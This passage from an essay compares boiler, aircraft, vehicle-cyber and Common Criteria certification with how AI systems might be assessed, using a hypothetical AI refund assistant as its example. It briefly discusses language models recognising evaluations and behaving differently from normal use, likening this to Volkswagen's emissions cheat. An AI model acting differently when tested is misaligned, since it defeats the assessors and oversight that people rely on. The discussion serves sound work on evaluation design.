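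But boiler inspectors did not have to deal with attackers, who can study an assessor's methods and try something else. Boilers also explode one at a time, so an insurer can pay for one accident out of the premiums on thousands of sound boilers. A flaw in a popular AI model could affect all its customers in the same week. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are harder to insure than cars because they are systemic and global. An insurer could probably cover the refund shop, whose losses are small and easy to count, but would struggle to price the theft of a leading model's weights.

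Recalls work less well for AI than for other products. Under the European CE marking system, many manufacturers declare for themselves that their products comply, keep the technical evidence and accept legal responsibility. Authorities check products already on sale and can order a recall. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own service, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

The factory visit is the easiest practice to borrow. An assessor could return to the refund shop without notice, export the live settings and compare them with those recorded during the original test. Liability would be harder to copy but perhaps more valuable. If assessors had to pay part of the loss from any fault they should have found, they would have a strong reason to search more thoroughly.

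### Aircraft

A regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can deliver it to airlines. The regulator and manufacturer first agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The resulting type certificate covers only the design, so the factory, each individual aircraft and any later design changes need separate approvals. As a result, an airliner stays closer to what was tested than any AI system does.

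The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to judge compliance on its behalf. Over time it delegated more of this work. Brundage and colleagues cite a finding that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail surface each time, and some of the FAA engineers who assessed the design did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off the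 software on two flights, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

An assessor who relied on Boeing's early description of MCAS would have evaluated a less powerful system than the one that flew, so the disasters were not simply a case of a manufacturer lying to its regulator. The refund shop could also mislead its assessor unintentionally, for example if a programmer raised the refund limit after the assessor had read the design document.

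Some Boeing staff had doubts, but they were under pressure. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who spoke up. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limits self-certification of safety-critical systems and gives whistleblowers more protection.

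Aviation's safety regime is at its best after something goes wrong. Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents, and aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and is free to criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules, because it is a separate agency. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. These reports and investigations help only if somebody acts on them. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

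AI developers have the records needed for a similar system. Much like flight recorders, the logs of Anthropic's cyber evaluations let the company reconstruct in July what its models had done in April. But nobody had read the logs in the meantime, and no independent body had a duty to investigate.

Aircraft make a good comparison because no outsider can fully check either an airliner or an advanced AI system, so every assessor has to rely on the maker for something and decide what to take on trust. The comparison is much weaker on speed. Rushby argues in *What Might a Science of Certification Look Like* that certification by prescribed methods works well in fields that are stable or change slowly, and less well where problems and solutions are new. Aircraft certification takes many months at least, while Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks.

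Type certification also deals mainly with accidents. Airlines and governments protect flights from hijackers by other means, such as passenger screening and, since 2001, reinforced cockpit doors. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Safety analysis of worn parts and tired pilots would be unlikely to predict that a defence against hijackers could help a pilot crash the aircraft deliberately. Aviation's strong safety record is therefore poor evidence of how well certification would work against deliberate attackers.

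An AI assessor who can personally check only some things should check the assumptions that everything else depends on. The safety of MCAS, for example, depended on one sensor and on the pilot reacting quickly. For the refund assistant, the assessor would check the code that compares the recipient with the original customer. Just before signing, the assessor should also ask both the engineers and their managers what has changed since each document was written.

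### Road vehicles

In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Unlike an exploding boiler, a hacked car has an attacker, and the rules that followed take this into account. United Nations Regulation 155 covers cyber security, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. In the EU, Regulation 155 has been compulsory for newly registered cars, vans, buses and lorries since 7 July 2024, according to *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026), a study of vehicles that depend heavily on software.

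The current version of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) starts with an assessment of the vehicle manufacturer. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks that the manufacturer has processes for finding risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers and responding to attacks. These processes must cover each vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. The manufacturer's certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can recheck the processes at any time and withdraw the certificate.

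The manufacturer needs this certificate before it can get approval for a type of vehicle. It must assess the risks to that vehicle, considering a long list of threats, including dishonest staff with access to its servers, infected USB sticks and fake software updates. The authority reads the risk assessment and the manufacturer's test results, then tests a vehicle to check whether the documented defences are in place. It tests by sampling, focusing on the risks the assessment rates as high.

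After approval, the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. It must also report any modification that affects the vehicle's cyber security, and the authority, rather than the manufacturer, decides whether the change requires new tests.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) adds a system for managing software updates. The manufacturer assigns an identification number, called an RXSWIN, to the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. According to itemis, a software vendor, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions a number covers, and must assess whether each update affects the existing approval. The rule applies to updates installed in a workshop or over the air.

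#### Is this the closest fit for AI?

Of the regimes compared here, vehicle regulation comes closest to what AI security needs. It is designed for products that change and that someone will try to attack. To sell a car, a manufacturer needs evidence about both the company and the vehicle, and has to keep that evidence up to date. In AI, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how the company manages its work, and a red-team report covers only the system as it was on the day of the test.

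Some of the smaller vehicle-approval rules would also suit AI. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't given it enough information to judge the vehicle. Apollo and Transluce can report that OpenAI withheld something, but OpenAI can still release the model. Manufacturers can keep sensitive documents on their own premises, as AI developers prefer to do, but they must make them available for inspection and keep them for ten years after production ends.

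The test is the weakest part, because the authority checks that the manufacturer's documented defences exist rather than hiring skilled people to break in by any route they can find. If the manufacturer underestimates a risk, the authority is also less likely to test it. *Using Cyber Digital Twins for Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing* (2021) points out that neither Regulation 155 nor ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard behind it, gives much detail on how to test a vehicle. A manufacturer can also apply to the authority of any participating country, so it could look for a lenient one.

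The regulation addresses this by requiring each authority to send the others its methods and minimum standards through a shared database before it grants its first approval. The others then have 14 days to comment. Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili), for example, set out its procedure in a 2022 document titled *UN Regulation No. 155*. If authorities still disagree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation. Even so, authorities do not fully trust one another. At one UN session, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of one another's company certificates, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

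Suppliers are a harder problem. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under Regulation 155. They have to manage their suppliers through contracts. But a car also connects to chargers, phone apps and trackers from companies that may have no contract with its manufacturer. Medam examined 75 such products and vehicle parts and found no law that requires the maker of a charger or tracker to tell the car manufacturer about a vulnerability. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but the reports go to public authorities.

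On Medam's interpretation, a tracker sold only for motorcycles falls under neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor Regulation 155, but the Act would cover it if its maker also sold it for cars. A researcher who wants to report a problem may not know whom to tell. Medam cites a study of 77 plug-in devices for cars that found no contact for the makers of 30. By May 2026, a UN group was working on how to approve components separately, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

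The refund shop also depends on other companies' products, so its contracts should oblige those suppliers to report flaws to it.

The comparison also has a technical limit, because further training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected places. An assessor could use a register of versions to see that the model had changed, but would still have to attack it again.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deception, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. AI assessors still need some similar evidence from normal use, such as logs of real refunds, to compare with what they saw in the test.

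The identification number may be the most useful thing to copy. The shop could give one number to the combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and refund limits that the assessor tested. It would record whether each change could affect the assessor's findings, and issue a new number if so. A customer or insurer could then check whether the assistant that handled a complaint was the one the report covers.

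Update delivery also needs testing, because repairs depend on it. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) found that an attacker near a Tesla could use a fake phone mast to block the car's access to update servers. An assessor could likewise ask the shop to show that it can switch off the assistant or replace its model while somebody is sending a flood of emails.

### Security products and the Ware Report

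Certification of computer security began with computers that many people could use at once. The US Defense Department was buying these in the 1960s, and in 1967 a task force began to study how to protect classified information on them. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) set out the task force's conclusions, which the department kept classified until 1975.

Ware distinguished between closed systems, in which every user had a security clearance and a protected terminal, and open systems, which outsiders could also use. The technology of the day could provide an acceptably secure closed system but not a secure open one. This was because nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors, such programs changed frequently, people did not thoroughly understand how systems failed, and certification techniques were not yet fully developed. Hardware could not be guaranteed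 free of errors either. Except perhaps for the hardware problem, all of this is also true of an AI agent that reads email from the public in 2026.

The task force recommended three types of certification. Design certification checks whether the hardware and software protections work as intended. A team separate from both the designers and the future users should do it. Installation certification checks the system where it will run, including the procedures and organisation around it. Recertification repeats some of the checks periodically, and also after malfunctions or changes. The task force also wanted outsiders to do some of the testing, and it wanted some penetration attempts on sensitive systems to be unannounced.

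For the refund assistant, design certification could cover the agent software before any shop used it. During installation certification, an assessor would discover that this shop had copied an administrator's permissions into the assistant's account. A new model would require recertification. Most AI certificates sold today cover one of these three stages, but buyers often assume they cover all of them.

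#### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Defense Department turned these ideas into a set of criteria known as the Orange Book, and the National Security Agency evaluated products against them. At a 2004 National Academies workshop, a panelist criticized the Orange Book's C2 rating, saying "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book and similar schemes. The maker first writes a document called a security target, which defines the product or part of a product under evaluation, the threats it should resist, the functions that resist them, and the assumptions about where and how people will use it. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and documents, repeats some of the maker's tests, and looks for vulnerabilities. A government body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

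Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. At level 1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as described. By level 4 it also examines the design and source code, and at level 7 the maker has to provide mathematical proofs about the design. The levels measure how deeply the laboratory examined the product, so a simple product with few protections can reach a higher level than a well-defended one. A higher level is still some evidence of resistance to attack, because the laboratory also tries attacks that take more skill and effort. But it judges the product only against the threats and assumptions in the security target.

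Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. It had met requirements written for organisations with non-hostile users and competent administrators. The next year, a worm called Blaster spread over the internet through computers running Windows 2000 and its successor. This did not make the certificate false, because it did not cover attackers like the worm's author.

#### How certified payment devices failed

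*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares the Ware Report with certification in the payments industry. The three security researchers had helped to break several certified devices.

The Ingenico i3300 was a terminal where shoppers inserted their card and typed their PIN. Its maker advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and the requirements for such terminals included resistance to devices that record PINs. But the i3300 had a compartment at the back where a criminal could hide such a device. Through a small hole in the case, the criminal could hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried the card details and PIN unencrypted. Criminals were already using similar attacks.

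Murdoch and colleagues could not find out who had evaluated the terminal, and nobody would give them the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the evaluation or issued a certificate. The British banks' association that ran this scheme described such terminals as "evaluated" instead of "certified", a distinction few shoppers would notice. Without a published report or a named laboratory, nobody could hold the laboratory responsible for bad work.

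The other case is more worrying because the evaluators did their job well. Banks used the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant computer, to protect cryptographic keys. Its hardware had earned the highest level under FIPS 140, an American standard, and had several layers of wire mesh, resin and sensors to stop anyone from opening it. The evaluation did not cover the banking software that ran on it, which decided who could do what with the keys.

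That software let the device use two kinds of key: strong ones of 112 bits and, for compatibility with older equipment, weak ones of 56 bits. It would not release a strong key protected only by a weak one. An attacker with access to the device could get around this rule as follows:

1. Have the device create two weak keys, and find each by trying every possibility, which took about two days in 2001.
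2. Join half of one key to half of the other. A strong key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not check that the halves belonged together.
3. Ask the device to export its secret keys, encrypted with this new key. The software accepted it as strong because its halves were different.
4. Decrypt the exported keys outside the device.

Guessing a 112-bit key could take up to 2^112 tries. Guessing two 56-bit keys separately takes at most 2 × 2^56, or 2^57, about 36 quadrillion times fewer. The attacker did not need to touch the mesh and sensors, which worked throughout. A certificate for the model behind the refund assistant could likewise be irrelevant if the weakness lay in the shop's own software.

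Laboratories' incentives made the problem worse because makers choose and pay the laboratory. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. They suggested that makers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification when others have to rely on the result. They also wanted a new evaluation whenever criminals become more capable, even if the product is unchanged.

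People who lose money may be among those who rely on a security evaluation. When bank customers disputed a withdrawal, banks sometimes cited a device's certification as evidence that the customer must have been careless or dishonest, but often refused to show the report. Customers could not tell whether the evaluation had covered the kind of attack they suspected. If a shop blames a customer for a refund that its certified AI assistant sent to someone else, that customer will also need the full report.

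#### What AI assessors can take from it

Common Criteria is arguably a better model for AI security than boiler or aircraft regulation, because the product, the attacker and the assumptions must be written down before the evaluation begins. Buyers can read this document, called the security target, to see what the certificate leaves out. But the higher assurance levels depend on a deeper understanding of the design, and nobody can read a model's weights the way an evaluator reads code. A certificate also applies to only one version, and an evaluation can take longer than a model stays on sale.

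The security target is still worth borrowing, provided the assessor helps set its boundaries. A two-page version for the refund assistant could state that the evaluation covers the agent software and the live account, assumes that the payment company's servers are secure, and includes attackers who can send email but not those who work for the shop. Readers could then object to an assumption before relying on the result.

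Common Criteria evaluators also rate an attack by how long it took, how much expertise and inside knowledge it required, how much access the attacker had and what equipment they used. A report that "one tester with a customer's account and no inside knowledge found this in three days" describes the danger better than a label such as "medium", and the rating can be updated if a published tool later cuts the three days to ten minutes.

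### How AI meets the conditions

The parts of an AI system differ in how well they meet the five conditions. The software that enforces the refund limit is in some ways more like a toaster than like the model. It changes only when somebody changes the code or settings, its possible failures are fairly well understood, and most of them will show up in the payment records. A certificate for it could stay informative for months if the shop controls changes, although attackers will still look for mistakes.

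The model meets hardly any of the conditions, and the protection of its weights meets few more, partly because a careful theft may go unnoticed. Assessors of these parts can learn more from vehicle regulators and the Ware Report than from UL.

| Regime | Does the product stay as tested? | Are its failures known? | Do tests resemble use? | Do people notice and trace failures? | Is it free of attackers? |
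|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers and appliances | Yes, with follow-up inspections | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Aircraft | Yes, and changes need approval | Mostly, though new software can surprise | Mostly | Yes, through recorders and independent investigators | Mostly; separate measures deal with hijackers |
| Road vehicles (cyber security) | No, but manufacturers register updates | Partly, from a shared list of threats | Partly | Partly, through monitoring and yearly reports | No |
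| Security products | Only the certified version | Partly | Only if the buyer's situation matches the assumptions | Often not | No |
| AI: software limits around the model | Until someone changes the code or settings | Mostly | Yes, if the test copy is accurate | Usually, if the records are complete | No |
| AI: the model's behaviour | No | No | Partly, and the model may recognise the test | Sometimes | No |
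| AI: protection of the weights | No, because staff, copies and networks change | Partly | Partly, since few testers can imitate a state | Often not | No |
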